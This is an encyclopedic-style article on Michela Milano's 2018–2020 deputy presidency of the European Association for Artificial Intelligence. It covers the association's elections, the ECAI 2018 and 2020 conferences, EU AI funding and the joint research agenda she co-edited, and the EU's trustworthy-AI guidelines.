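# Michela Milano as deputy president of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI)

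## Was Michela Milano president of EurAI?

Michela Milano was never president of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), the umbrella body of Europe's national AI societies. She was its deputy president from July 2018 until sometime between September 2020 and January 2021. Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, was president for nearly all of that time.

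Milano has been a full professor at the University of Bologna since April 2016, according to the university's *Michela Milano* page. Her field is constraint programming, in which a programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and the computer searches for one. She combines it with other optimization methods to build decision support systems, which are software that helps people plan things like regional energy policy or factory maintenance. She also directs the Digital Society Center at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research foundation in Trento, according to *Michela Milano* in FBK Magazine.

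### The association and its elections

EurAI began in July 1982 as the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI), with a constitutional meeting at Orsay in France. Its aim, as stated on its *About* page, is to promote the study, research and application of AI in Europe. Its formal objectives are to promote the science and technology of AI, encourage its teaching, publish a journal of information on the subject, sponsor a conference every two years and establish "a European computer network". The last objective suggests that the text is old.

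The association's present name dates from 2015, when Michael Wooldridge, then its president, proposed it at the General Assembly in Buenos Aires and the member societies agreed unanimously. According to *Minutes of the ECCAI 2015 General Assembly Meeting* (Lakemeyer, 2015), Wooldridge wanted the association to remain an umbrella body but to do more to shape AI in Europe, including by "taking a more active role in Brussels".

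EurAI's members are societies, not individual researchers. A society qualifies if it is a European scientific association concerned with AI and has at least 25 people actively working in the field. The number of member societies varies with the date and perhaps with the method of counting. There were 29 in 2014, two of them inactive. Milano gives the number as 25 in her CV, while IIIA-CSIC, a Spanish AI research institute, gave it as 28 during Carles Sierra's presidency (2020 to 2024).

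These societies meet once a year in the General Assembly, which EurAI's *General Assembly* page describes as the association's highest authority. Under the ECCAI statutes, which still applied during Milano's term, each country has two representatives with one vote each. If a country has several AI societies, they have to agree on the same two people. The assembly approves the budget, admits and expels members, and elects and dismisses the board. Most decisions need a simple majority, but admitting a new society or changing the statutes requires two thirds.

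Candidates for the board come from among the representatives. Board members serve two-year terms, and nobody may serve more than three terms in a row. Officially, the assembly elects the board, whose members then choose a chairman and a vice-chairman among themselves. In 2016, however, the assembly voted on a list of candidates that already had "President", "Vice President" and "Treasurer" next to three of the names, so the member societies knew which office each person would hold and in effect approved the choice.

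Sources use different titles for the same offices. The statutes use "chairman" for the president and "vice-chairman" for the deputy president. For O'Sullivan's election as deputy president in August 2016, the minutes use "Vice President", while Irish Tech News' *Professor Barry O'Sullivan elected as Deputy President* (2016) uses "Deputy President". Some of Milano's biographies, including the Italy-Canada Chamber of Commerce's *Michela Milano*, also use "Vice President" for this office.

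### Milano's years on the board

Milano is not on EurAI's own list of former presidents, which is the clearest evidence on the question. The list has sixteen names, from Wolfgang Bibel in 1982 to Sierra, whose presidency ended in 2024. O'Sullivan is listed for 2018 to 2020. The only one from Italy is Oliviero Stock, who served from 1992 to 1994.

There is also no obvious gap in which she might have served as acting president. The organisers of the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), EurAI's main scientific meeting, announced that O'Sullivan would chair the General Assembly on 31 August 2020. *EurAI's General Assembly* (ECAI 2020, 2020) still gave his title as EurAI's president. He was therefore president until at least the final weeks before the association had a new board.

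Milano and O'Sullivan had both joined the board at the Prague assembly on 20 August 2014. Two members left at that assembly after their "maximal three consecutive terms" (Lakemeyer, 2014, *Minutes of the ECCAI 2014 General Assembly Meeting*). Milano and O'Sullivan were the only two nominees for new members, and the assembly elected both unanimously.

Two years later, in The Hague, the general assembly unanimously elected six board members. *Minutes of the EurAI 2016 General Assembly Meeting* (Lakemeyer, 2016) lists Lakemeyer as the candidate for president, O'Sullivan for vice president and Steven Schockaert for treasurer. It lists Hector Geffner, Catholijn Jonker and Milano without an office, so Milano began her second term as an ordinary board member.

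She did do some work for the association in this period. In the spring of 2016 she edited the year's first newsletter, EurAI's *Bulletin #1 (2016)* (2016), which carried a report on the coming ECAI, a call for societies to bid for the 2020 conference and a calendar of AI meetings across Europe. Readers who wanted to advertise a conference, a school or a journal issue were to write to her in Bologna. This modest job put her in contact with the member societies two years before she took a senior office.

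Milano became deputy president in the summer of 2018, succeeding O'Sullivan, who became president. The General Assembly met in Stockholm on 18 July, and Milano's *Curriculum Vitae* lists her deputy presidency as starting on 19 July, which would fit a new board taking over directly after the assembly.

| Board term | President | Milano's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Michael Wooldridge | Board member |
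| 2016–2018 | Gerhard Lakemeyer | Board member; O'Sullivan was deputy president |
| 2018–2020 | Barry O'Sullivan | Deputy president |
| From 2020 | Carles Sierra | Not on the new board |

O'Sullivan had followed Lakemeyer as president, but the limit on board terms prevented Milano from following O'Sullivan in 2020. O'Sullivan became president after two terms on the board, when he could still serve a third. Milano became deputy president also after two terms, so she spent her third term in that office. By the summer of 2020, both had served the six years that the statutes allow, and neither could stand again without a break.

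### What the deputy president does

Under the statutes of her time, the deputy president had few formal powers. The deputy chaired the General Assembly if the president was absent, and both had to sign any act that committed the association, so the president could not bind EurAI alone. (Under the statutes as amended in May 2026, the president signs with any one director (EurAI, 2026).) The deputy had no authority over the other board members. The board decided by majority, and the president had the casting vote in a tie.

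The statutes did not describe most of the work. Milano writes in her CV that both office-holders were responsible for "representing the Association" in Europe and internationally, which they did by sitting on panels on policy and strategy. This is her own description, but her predecessor's record supports it. As deputy president, O'Sullivan briefed the 2017 General Assembly on activities he was leading in Brussels for EurAI. O'Sullivan (2017), in *EurAI General Assembly Meeting 2017*, described plans for an event that would bring the member societies together with the European Commission, industry and governments. The purpose was to make sure that Commission officials knew of EurAI and understood its size.

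In one well-documented case, Milano spoke under her EurAI title at a business forum on AI in Montréal in September 2019, in the middle of her term. The regional government of Emilia-Romagna, its development agency ART-ER and the Italy-Canada Chamber of Commerce held the forum, which the European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *1st Canada-Italy Business Forum On AI* (2019) dates to 17 and 18 September. The title slide of her presentation, Milano (2019), *European AI Strategy*, correctly gives her title as "EurAI Deputy President", and a later slide identifies O'Sullivan as president.

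The talk also shows how loosely the word "representing" can apply. Her slides set out the European Commission's strategy, its planned spending and the main European research initiatives. They contain no position that EurAI's assembly or board had adopted. An audience in Montréal would have learned something useful about the Commission's intentions from EurAI's deputy president, but not what Europe's AI societies wanted.

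Some of the work Milano did outside EurAI is also easy to mistake for EurAI's. From April 2020, for example, she sat on a programme committee of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. She was there for Italy's ministry of universities and research, as a member of the Italian delegation.

### Two mismatches in the record

Milano gives 11 January 2021 as the end of her deputy presidency, but EurAI already had a new board by then. EurAI's *Board Composition* page lists nine members as "elected September 2020", with Sierra as president. Neither Milano nor O'Sullivan is among them.

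The three-term limit explains why she left the board, but not the later date. Under the statutes, the board elects its vice-chairman "internally", so it is hard to see how she could have kept the office for another four months after leaving the board. However, the page names only a president and a treasurer, so it does not settle who was deputy president that autumn. Both sides' dates also have problems. The last 2020 assembly on EurAI's list took place on 31 August, not in September, and Milano's CV contains at least one impossible pair of dates, an engineering degree that starts in October 1998 and ends in March 1994. No document explains the January date.

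September 2020 is probably the safer end point, because it comes from the association's own record of its board. The choice makes little practical difference. The main work Milano claims for the end of her term is a contribution to the Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda, a plan for a European partnership on AI, data and robotics. It was published in September 2020, so it was written during her term whichever end date is used. Attributing anything from the last months of that year to her as deputy president would require separate evidence.

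The other mismatch concerns the start of the term. In the CV entry for her deputy presidency, Milano writes that "during my term" she contributed to *The European Artificial Intelligence Landscape*, a report she dates to 18 April 2018, three months before the date she gives for the start of her term. In April 2018 she was an ordinary board member, O'Sullivan was deputy president and Lakemeyer was president.

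Milano could still very well have worked on the report as a board member, a role she had held since 2014. She also mentions follow-up meetings, some of which may have taken place after July. But the report is not an achievement of her deputy presidency, and O'Sullivan was leading EurAI's work in Brussels in the months before it appeared.

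## What happened at EurAI's conferences during her term?

Two editions of ECAI took place while Milano was deputy president. The first was a joint meeting in Stockholm with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main worldwide conferences. According to Lakemeyer's 2016 minutes, the organisers planned it for 13 to 19 July 2018, so Milano's term began on its last scheduled day. The second, ECAI 2020, moved online because of COVID-19. Milano helped run its track for applied AI.

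### Stockholm, July 2018

The European Commission announced an AI strategy on 25 April 2018, and on 18 July the Stockholm conference held three sessions on what Europe should do about AI. The first concerned the AI-on-demand platform, a planned EU-funded store of AI tools, data and expertise. Two associations, euRobotics and its counterpart for data, the Big Data Value Association (BDVA), organised and moderated the session to gather ideas from the platform's potential users and contributors. Anyone who could represent part of the AI community could apply to join the panel by offering one or two "core ideas". The announcement, euRobotics' *The Future European AI Ecosystem and on demand platform* (2018), dates from when the panel was still open, so it does not show whether anyone spoke for EurAI.

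O'Sullivan spoke for EurAI in both afternoon sessions. The programme, IJCAI's *The Future of AI in Europe*, lists him on a panel with Khalil Rouhana, a deputy director-general at the Commission, and Peter Eriksson, Sweden's minister for digital development. The other panelists were Bazmi Hussein of the engineering company ABB, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Max Tegmark of MIT and Morten Irgens of CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers launched that year. In the next session, Cécile Huet of the Commission presented the strategy and the funding on offer. Several associations had been invited to describe how they supported AI, and O'Sullivan then spoke as head of EurAI alongside the presidents of BDVA and euRobotics.

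That last description may be wrong, because O'Sullivan was still deputy president when he spoke if the new board did not take over until the next day. IJCAI gives only his affiliations, EurAI and University College Cork. It does not list Milano in either session.

Commission officials evidently knew of EurAI by July 2018, as O'Sullivan had wanted. These sessions are poor evidence that EurAI influenced the strategy, since the Commission had announced it twelve weeks earlier.

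### ECAI 2020

The 2016 General Assembly had unanimously chosen Santiago de Compostela, Spain, to host ECAI 2020. Alberto Bugarín, of the city's university, presented a modest bid, with estimated early fees of €425 for members of EurAI's societies and €125 for students, and a break-even point of 309 attendees. Lakemeyer does not list Milano among the board members present, and the choice was up to the member societies anyway.

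EurAI delegates most of the work on an ECAI to three chairs. A local organising chair handles the venue and budget, a program chair handles the papers, and a conference chair coordinates the two. The association keeps final responsibility, approves the committees through its board, and splits any surplus equally with the host society, according to EurAI's *The Procedure for Bidding for the ECAI Conference*. As a board member, Milano therefore had some responsibility for ECAI 2020, but this is little evidence of how much work she did on it.

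The theme of ECAI 2020 was "Paving the way towards Human-Centric AI", according to *24th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI 2020)*, a notice from ILLC, a logic institute in Amsterdam. The theme seems to have had a limited effect on what researchers submitted. Machine learning accounted for 31% of submissions, language processing for 12%, and computer vision and knowledge representation for 9% each. Explainable AI, which tries to make a system's decisions understandable to people, accounted for 4%.

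On 11 March 2020 the organisers of ECAI 2020 still fully expected to meet in Santiago from 8 to 12 June. Two days later they postponed the conference to the end of August, and on 8 June they moved it entirely online. ECAI 2020's *COVID Awareness* (2020) carries the statements announcing both changes, signed by the conference's three main chairs and by O'Sullivan for EurAI. The small group that managed the crisis included O'Sullivan but not Milano. Its other members were the program chair Giuseppe De Giacomo, the conference chair Jérôme Lang, and Senén Barro and Bugarín from the local team. Carsten Lutz, who had experience running another conference online, joined later.

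When the conference moved online, the organisers dropped all attendance fees and charged only authors whose papers had been accepted. They paid €350, or €190 for students, and one fee could cover several papers. Authors recorded 12-minute talks and then answered questions live. The organisers added a day to the main programme to keep the sessions short. With workshops and other events, the whole conference ran from 29 August to 8 September.

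ECAI 2020 was much larger than ECAI 2016 in The Hague, the previous edition that EurAI had held without IJCAI:

| | ECAI 2016 | ECAI 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 633 | 1,443, including 80 two-page "highlights" |
| Full papers accepted | 177 | 362 |
| Shorter papers accepted | 123 | 36 highlights |
| Participants | 646 | More than 5,000 |
| Countries represented | 48 | 120 |

The attendance figures are hard to compare. The 646 people in The Hague had registered for an in-person conference, while anyone could join ECAI 2020 online for free. *The world's elite in Artificial Intelligence will meet in Santiago de Compostela* gives the figure of more than 5,000 without specifying whether it counts people who registered or people who watched. It was published by CiTIUS, the research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela that organised the event.

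Submissions are a better measure of growth because the paper deadline, which ILLC gives as 15 November 2019, fell before the pandemic, when authors still expected to travel to the conference. Full-paper submissions alone came to 1,363, more than twice the total for 2016. Reviewers accepted about 27% of them, compared with 28% in 2016, so the conference roughly doubled in size without becoming much harder to get into. Authors based in Europe, including Israel, sent 41% of the submissions, and authors in Asia sent 33%.

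### Milano's part in the programme

Milano's clearest contribution to ECAI 2020 was chairing the tenth Conference on Prestigious Applications of Intelligent Systems (PAIS) with Bistra Dilkina of the University of Southern California. PAIS is a small conference within ECAI for AI systems that people use, or are about to use, outside the laboratory.

ECAI 2020's *PAIS2020 Call for Papers* covered two kinds of application, systems that had been in production for some time and systems still in field testing. For a system in production, authors had to describe its benefits, how they had applied or improved the AI methods, and how much those methods had contributed to its success. For a system in field testing, they had to make a convincing case that it would be worth using, which is an easier requirement to meet because nobody yet knows how such a system will perform in regular use. The call listed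 sixteen suggested topics, including "Safe, Explainable, and Trustworthy AI" and constraints, planning and scheduling, which are close to Milano's own research.

The chairs scheduled paper submissions for late November 2019, authors' replies to reviewers for January and decisions for 20 January 2020, so most of the selection work was due before the pandemic disrupted the conference. The proceedings contain 12 PAIS papers. ECAI 2020's *PAIS* (2020) lists the track in three one-hour slots, on the mornings of 31 August, 1 September and 2 September.

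This was real scientific work, but Milano did not need her EurAI post to do it. Dilkina did the same job from California, and the call lists Milano's affiliation as the University of Bologna and does not mention EurAI. The work was also a small part of a conference with nearly 400 other accepted papers.

She probably became a co-editor of the proceedings through her role in PAIS. Six of the seven editors of *ECAI 2020* (De Giacomo, Catalá and colleagues, 2020) were the two PAIS chairs, the program chair, the conference chair and the two leaders of the local team. The seventh, Alejandro Catalá, managed the final versions of the papers. O'Sullivan, who represented EurAI in the decisions about the pandemic, was not an editor.

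O'Sullivan also led the association's own events at the conference. These included the General Assembly, a talk by the winner of EurAI's dissertation award, and an online meeting to honour new EurAI fellows, which replaced the usual lunch. ECAI 2020's *EurAI TRACK* (2020) lists O'Sullivan as chairman of the fellows' meeting.

### The session with CLAIRE

On 4 September CLAIRE used the conference to present its plans for European AI research to an audience of more than 140. Three of its founders, Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and Philipp Slusallek, led the session. They announced "planned joint works with EurAI", which CLAIRE (2020) said would increase synergy in the European AI community. They also covered CLAIRE's response to a Commission white paper on AI, its part in new research networks and a task force to bring in industry. De Giacomo, the program chair of ECAI 2020, presented a plan to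 support research within CLAIRE.

It is hard to give Milano any credit for the joint work. CLAIRE did not specify what the work would be, and its account of the session names neither her nor O'Sullivan. Someone at EurAI presumably agreed to the plan while the two were in office, but a new board under Sierra took over that same month, so other people were responsible for carrying it out.

EurAI and CLAIRE became closer. EurAI's current list of board members shows Hoos as president and Fredrik Heintz, who sat on the expert panel at the 2020 session, as responsible for relations with the EU. In 2025 EurAI and CLAIRE, by then renamed CAIRNE, organised a panel on the future of AI in Europe, with Hoos as moderator. *EurAI & CAIRNE Event* (2025), the description on ECAI 2025's website, starts from the view that Europe still lagged behind the US and China in AI despite large investments.

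### From every two years to every year

ECAI took place every two years throughout Milano's term. According to EurAI's *History of ECAI*, EurAI and its predecessor held it in every even-numbered year from 1982 to 2022, and it has been yearly since the 2023 edition in Kraków. There was no ECAI in 2019, when the General Assembly met in Macau instead.

At the 2017 General Assembly in Melbourne, the summer before Milano became deputy president, the member societies considered a yearly conference and agreed unanimously that it "would not be worthwhile". O'Sullivan's minutes give no reasons. They list only Lakemeyer and O'Sullivan as attending from the board, so there is no sign that Milano took part in the discussion.

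EurAI probably reversed this decision after she left, though the date is unclear. The change was public by the summer of 2022, when CiTIUS reported after the General Assembly in Vienna that ECAI would "soon" become yearly. An earlier sign is an undated bidding procedure in which EurAI asks societies whether they want to host "ECAI-23, ECAI-25 or any of them" and directs questions to Carles Sierra. Sierra became president in September 2020, so the document was probably written after that.

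The decision to make ECAI yearly seems most likely to have come between September 2020 and the summer of 2022. An earlier date is possible because, under the same procedure, the assembly is supposed to choose a host about four years ahead, which for the 2023 conference would have meant 2019, in the middle of Milano's term. But EurAI was not keeping to that interval by then, since it gave the 2024 conference to Santiago only in 2022. Without a record of an earlier vote, the yearly ECAI should not count as a change made under O'Sullivan and Milano.

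The only reason CiTIUS gives for the change is the interest in AI and the field's constant progress. Growth in submissions probably helped too, since a larger conference could more plausibly fill a programme every year. When the assembly rejected a yearly conference in 2017, the latest ECAI had attracted 633 submissions. The next one EurAI held on its own attracted more than twice as many. None of the organisers explicitly linked this growth to the change, so the connection is an inference.

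EurAI chose Santiago again for ECAI 2024 because the online ECAI 2020 had been such a success, according to ECAI 2023's *Next ECAI conferences*. This time the city would host the conference in person.

The following year, more than four years after Milano's deputy presidency had ended, the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence hosted ECAI in her own city, Bologna. She is one of the editors of the proceedings, Lynce, Murano and colleagues (2025), *ECAI 2025*, along with Federico Chesani and Andrea Omicini, also of the University of Bologna. Most of the editors in 2020 had chaired some part of the conference, so she may also have had an organising role in 2025, but the editorship alone does not establish one. The program chairs were Inês Lynce and Aniello Murano, according to INESC-ID's *Inês Lynce's role at record-breaking ECAI 2025 featured in Il Mattino* (2025).

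## What did EurAI and Milano seek from European research funding?

EurAI and other associations jointly backed a large public-private partnership for AI research. EurAI made its clearest request in a research agenda that it published with four of them in September 2020, and Milano was one of the agenda's chief editors. Earlier events that people might cite as EurAI lobbying for money, including a workshop in 2018 and Milano's talk in Montréal, contain much less that can be attributed to EurAI or to her.

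### The January 2018 workshop

In January 2018 EurAI and the European Commission held a workshop in Brussels on the state of AI in Europe. It led to the Commission's *The European Artificial Intelligence landscape* (2018), which Milano cites in her CV. According to the report, the organisers wanted to take stock of the field and find opportunities for countries to work together. Speakers covered 17 countries that were then EU members, plus Israel, Norway and Switzerland.

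Charlotte Stix, a Commission programme officer, wrote up the results in *The European AI Landscape* (2018). She concluded that Europe had excellent researchers and a lively start-up scene, but that these were "scattered throughout Europe" while international competition was fierce. Even within Belgium, academic research had one main funding body in Flanders and another in Wallonia. From 2011 to 2017, the Flemish body accepted 175 of 832 AI-related applications and spent about €6.7 million a year on the field, while the Walloon body accepted 67 of 241 and spent about €1.8 million a year.

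After the national presentations, O'Sullivan led a discussion of what was holding Europe back. Participants said that several countries lacked money for AI research and that Europe needed to spend more on fundamental research, which could later benefit companies. They also wanted more investment in start-ups and suggested that national funding bodies deal with a shortage of research engineers, who build the systems researchers rely on.

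The report ends with ten proposed next steps. One is more European and national funding for research on AI systems and their large-scale effects, including safety. Others are a shared data infrastructure, pooled computing resources and a possible European research centre for AI modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The report gives no funding figures for any of the ten.

These proposals are not EurAI's demands. The discussion took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot tell which ideas came from EurAI's people. According to a disclaimer on the first page, the report represents only the input gathered at the workshop. National authorities had not reviewed it, and it did not represent the Commission's views.

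The report does not mention Milano, even in its lists of presenters and attendees, although O'Sullivan and Lakemeyer, then EurAI's president, both attended. Fabrizio Riguzzi spoke for the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence. The first page credits Stix with drawing up the report and a colleague at the Commission with additional editing, and it lists O'Sullivan as the contact at EurAI. Milano may have helped to plan the workshop or commented on a draft, which would fit the claim in her CV that she contributed to the report's "definition".

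### The Commission's plans

The European Commission published its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in April 2018, a week after the workshop report. It put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America.

To catch up, the Commission planned to raise its own spending on AI by around 70%, to about €1.5 billion for 2018–2020, through Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. It expected existing public-private partnerships to add €2.5 billion. If governments and other companies made similar efforts, total investment would pass €20 billion by the end of 2020. The Commission then wanted more than €20 billion in every year of the following decade, most of it from governments and companies. This was very ambitious, since it estimated that all public and private research spending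 on AI in the EU was €4–5 billion in 2017.

The strategy shares several ideas with the workshop, such as stronger research centres and better access to data, and Commission staff had three months to use what they heard there. But these ideas were common in 2018, and 24 member states and Norway had also agreed on 10 April to work together on AI. The overlap is weak evidence that EurAI influenced the strategy, and there is no sign that EurAI influenced the amount of funding.

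In December 2018 the Commission followed up with the Coordinated Plan on AI, which was meant to align member states' spending and strategies. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Stix, 2019), the plan was not binding and kept the €20 billion targets. It also announced a new public-private partnership on AI, in which the Commission would fund research, while companies and researchers would advise it on topics and commit their own resources. The plan referred to cooperation between the data association BDVA and the robotics association euRobotics as the basis for the partnership, and EurAI became involved later.

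### Milano's figures in Montréal

Milano presented these plans at the Montréal business forum in September 2019. She cited the €1.5 billion for 2018–2020 and the Commission's proposals for 2021–2027. These included about €100 billion for Horizon Europe and €2.5 billion for AI under Digital Europe, a new programme to spread the use of digital technology.

The €100 billion was for research of all kinds. Her slides listed €53 billion of it for "global challenges and industrial competitiveness", which covered AI and many other fields. They also listed €16.6 billion for the European Research Council, which funds researchers' own ideas, and €10.5 billion for the European Innovation Council, which supports new products and companies.

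The final budgets were a little smaller. The regulations the EU adopted in April 2021 gave Horizon Europe about €95.5 billion and set aside about €2.1 billion for AI within Digital Europe.

In her slides, Milano did not ask for more money or for a different division of it. She ended with five "relevant EU initiatives": the AI-on-demand platform, the research networks CLAIRE and ELLIS, a proposed flagship project on human-centric AI, and the planned public-private partnership. EurAI was not on the list. She may have argued for more when she spoke.

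### The High-Level Expert Group

Her slides also described the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), which the Commission had appointed in 2018 to advise it on ethics, policy and investment. Milano was not one of its 52 members, of whom 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia Mobile Phones, chaired the group. Its vice-chairs were Nozha Boujemaa of Inria, the French computer science institute, for the ethics guidelines and O'Sullivan for policy and investment.

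O'Sullivan's half of the work led to 33 recommendations on policy and investment in June 2019. For research, the group wanted a strategic roadmap and more money for fundamental and purpose-driven work, distributed with less bureaucracy. It also called on Europe to train, keep and attract more AI researchers.

EurAI's president was therefore well placed to influence the advice the Commission received on funding. However, the recommendations were the group's own, and more of its members came from companies than from universities. The recommendations are not evidence of what EurAI's member societies wanted or what Milano did.

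### The joint research agenda

EurAI and Milano both had a direct part in the Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda (SRIDA), the plan for the partnership announced in 2018. BDVA and euRobotics started it without them and published a first draft for consultation, *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda for an AI PPP*, in June 2019. A second draft followed in September.

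At the end of 2019 the Commission invited EurAI, CLAIRE and ELLIS to join the two associations, according to CLAIRE's *Release of the Joint Strategic Research Innovation and Deployment Agenda*. The three AI organisations already had some contact with the drafters of the September version, but neither Milano nor O'Sullivan edited that version. All five organisations released the third version on 22 September 2020, according to the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership's announcement, *Release of the Joint Strategic Research Innovation and Deployment Agenda*.

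Milano was one of four chief editors of this version, the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership's *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda* (2020). She was the only one from the three AI organisations; Sonja Zillner and Edward Curry came from BDVA and David Bisset from euRobotics. She was also on the eight-person team for the "deep dive" on AI, a long chapter new to this version, along with O'Sullivan, Morten Irgens of CLAIRE and Arnold Smeulders of ELLIS. These credits support the statement in her CV that she took part in writing the agenda, "setting up a deep dive on AI".

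The agenda, dated September 2020, already describes Milano as the "former deputy president of EurAI". This is another reason to prefer September to the January date in her CV for the end of her term. However, the surviving file is marked version 3.1, so someone may have updated the titles after the release.

The AI team put a draft online in mid-August 2020 with 16 questions and gave people three weeks to respond. It received 196 responses, 11 of them from Italy. Academia sent 134 and start-ups and smaller companies only 16, so the team grouped the answers by type of respondent to correct for the imbalance. The agenda describes the consultation in some detail but mentions no vote by EurAI's member societies.

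### What the agenda asked for

The AI chapter argued for public money mainly because Europe had too little private money. It said that European salaries were not competitive, risk capital was scarce and talented researchers were leaving, so government funding mattered more than it would elsewhere. It called for large research missions built around specific challenges, a permanent cross-border network of excellence, and shared infrastructure for data and computing. It also called for simpler funding schemes that would reduce the time researchers spend applying for and managing grants.

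The chapter suggests several programmes that the partnership could help to fund. One would use automated reasoning to make AI systems safe and correct. Another would apply planning, scheduling and optimisation to the use of resources, which the authors considered a European strength. The second programme is very close to Milano's research, and a later passage on search methods mentions constraint programming. She may well have written these parts, but the credits do not show who wrote each passage.

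For the partnership as a whole, the editors proposed five "investment areas":

- bringing the AI, data and robotics communities together
- skills and public acceptance
- support for innovation, including access to data, test facilities and finance
- standards and regulation
- research excellence

EurAI and Milano wanted to draw on Horizon Europe for research and on Digital Europe for infrastructure. The chapter on the five areas lists priorities and gives no budget for any of them. Only one area is mainly about research, which reflects industry's large say in the coalition behind the agenda.

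The editors cited the two existing partnerships as evidence that partnerships bring in private money. They gave a "leverage ratio", a measure of private investment relative to public funding, of 6.95 for the data partnership in 2017 and 3.6 for the robotics partnership. These figures come from the partnerships' own monitoring reports. They are weaker evidence than they look, because companies might have made some of the same investments without a partnership.

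### The partnership and its €2.6 billion

The five organisations founded the AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra) on 21 May 2021 to represent the private side of the partnership. Adra and the Commission signed an agreement on 23 June. In Adra's *European Commission and the AI, Data and Robotics Association sign partnership* (2021), Fredrik Heintz, EurAI's director of EU affairs, said that Europe had to lead both in research and in turning it into products and services. Milano and O'Sullivan had left EurAI's board by then.

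The press release announced a joint investment of €2.6 billion, which *Partnership on AI, Data, and Robotics*, an article in Communications of the ACM, calls the partnership's budget. That term overstates the commitment. The European Commission's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Co-programmed European Partnership for Artificial Intelligence, Data* (2021) is not legally binding, and under it the Commission "envisages" spending up to €1.3 billion, and Adra's members up to the same amount, between 2021 and 2030.

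The members' half consists of contributions in kind, such as the part of a project's costs that the EU does not cover. For example, if the EU paid €700,000 towards a project with eligible costs of €1 million, the €300,000 covered by the participants would count towards the members' half. Researchers and companies compete for the Commission's half through open calls, and neither Adra nor EurAI distributes it.

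The associations did gain influence over the subjects of those calls. The agreement made the SRIDA the basis for setting yearly priorities, and the Commission promised to take Adra's advice into account when drafting its work programmes. National delegations then review the drafts.

The partnership still exists, and the Commission's partnerships of this type run until 2030, according to EU Reporter. Adra's *Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (2023) succeeded the agenda that Milano edited. Adra's *About Us* lists EurAI among the five founders and now places more emphasis on Europe's "strategic autonomy" and European-made technology.

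### Milano as delegate and grant-holder

Milano had two other connections to the same funding. The partnership falls under Cluster 4 of Horizon Europe, which covers digital technology, industry and space, and she had joined that cluster's programme committee for Italy in April 2020. In her CV she describes reading the draft programmes, consulting Italian researchers and companies, and sending feedback to the Commission. Delegations also negotiate the topics and their budgets. In the summer of 2020 she was editing an agenda meant to influence Cluster 4 while advising on the cluster for her government.

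Milano also received EU research funding. According to the European Commission, the AI-on-demand platform it had promised in its 2018 strategy began in 2019 under a project called AI4EU. Milano took part in AI4EU for the University of Bologna and coordinated a follow-up project, StairwAI.

Besides building a website for sharing tools and data, AI4EU ran eight pilots with industry, carried out research in five areas of AI and set up an observatory for ethics, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *AI4EU*. The EU's call for proposals, published on CORDIS, also required a strategic research agenda for AI covering ethical, legal and social questions. The EU was therefore funding policy advice as well, and the project's results fed into a research agenda for Europe.

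Milano's involvement continued after she left EurAI. She led the Bologna team in AI4Europe, a successor project that ran from July 2022 to December 2025. The EU provided about €9 million, shared among all participants. The University of Bologna lists University College Cork, O'Sullivan's university, as the coordinator.

The SRIDA's case for more funding came largely from people whose institutions could expect to compete for the money, which is a reason to discount it slightly. But Milano lists her roles openly, and it is hard to get expert advice on AI research from people who have no stake in it.

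### EurAI's own voice

EurAI's most direct statement on the partnership is a short endorsement at the front of the SRIDA, which O'Sullivan signed as president. He called a partnership "an important mechanism" for bringing researchers and industry together, and welcomed the chance to work with euRobotics and BDVA. He did not name a sum or any research priorities. CLAIRE was more specific, and prepared ten recommendations for the partnership in autumn 2019.

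One possible reason for the difference is that EurAI had less to ask for. In her 2019 survey, Stix listed CLAIRE and ELLIS among the proposals for pan-European AI laboratories, which would need large and lasting budgets. She grouped EurAI with smaller collaborations. An umbrella body that runs a conference and gives awards can support more spending on AI without needing a new institution of its own.

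More recently, EurAI has raised the question of Europe's dependence on others without asking for funding. It organised a panel with CAIRNE in 2025, described in ECAI's *The Future of AI in Europe and Beyond* (2025). The organisers asked whether Europe should worry about relying on AI "made elsewhere", especially in the public sector, and whether too many people were "betting on the same horse". These questions were prompts for debate and do not commit EurAI to an answer. The concern goes back at least to Milano's time. The first objective in the 2020 agenda was European sovereignty over technology and know-how, and the AI chapter included a warning that AI would come from other continents if Europe did not embrace it.

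## What did EurAI and Milano say about trustworthy AI?

Milano publicly supported the EU's aim of building AI that people can trust. She thought it was both ethically right and a way for Europe to compete with the US and China. It is unclear whether EurAI took a position of its own. Its president, O'Sullivan, sat on the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG) that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines, but he led its work on policy and investment, not on ethics.

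### The guidelines of April 2019

The HLEG presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They include robustness, both technical and social, because a system can do harm even when its makers mean well.

Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, described how the experts moved from principles to practice. According to Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, they started with four principles grounded in fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these they derived seven requirements, and then wrote questions that developers could use to check their own systems. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists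 the requirements:

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and keep control of the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data, check its quality and control access to it |
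| Transparency | People know that they are dealing with AI and can get an explanation that suits them |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible to people with disabilities |
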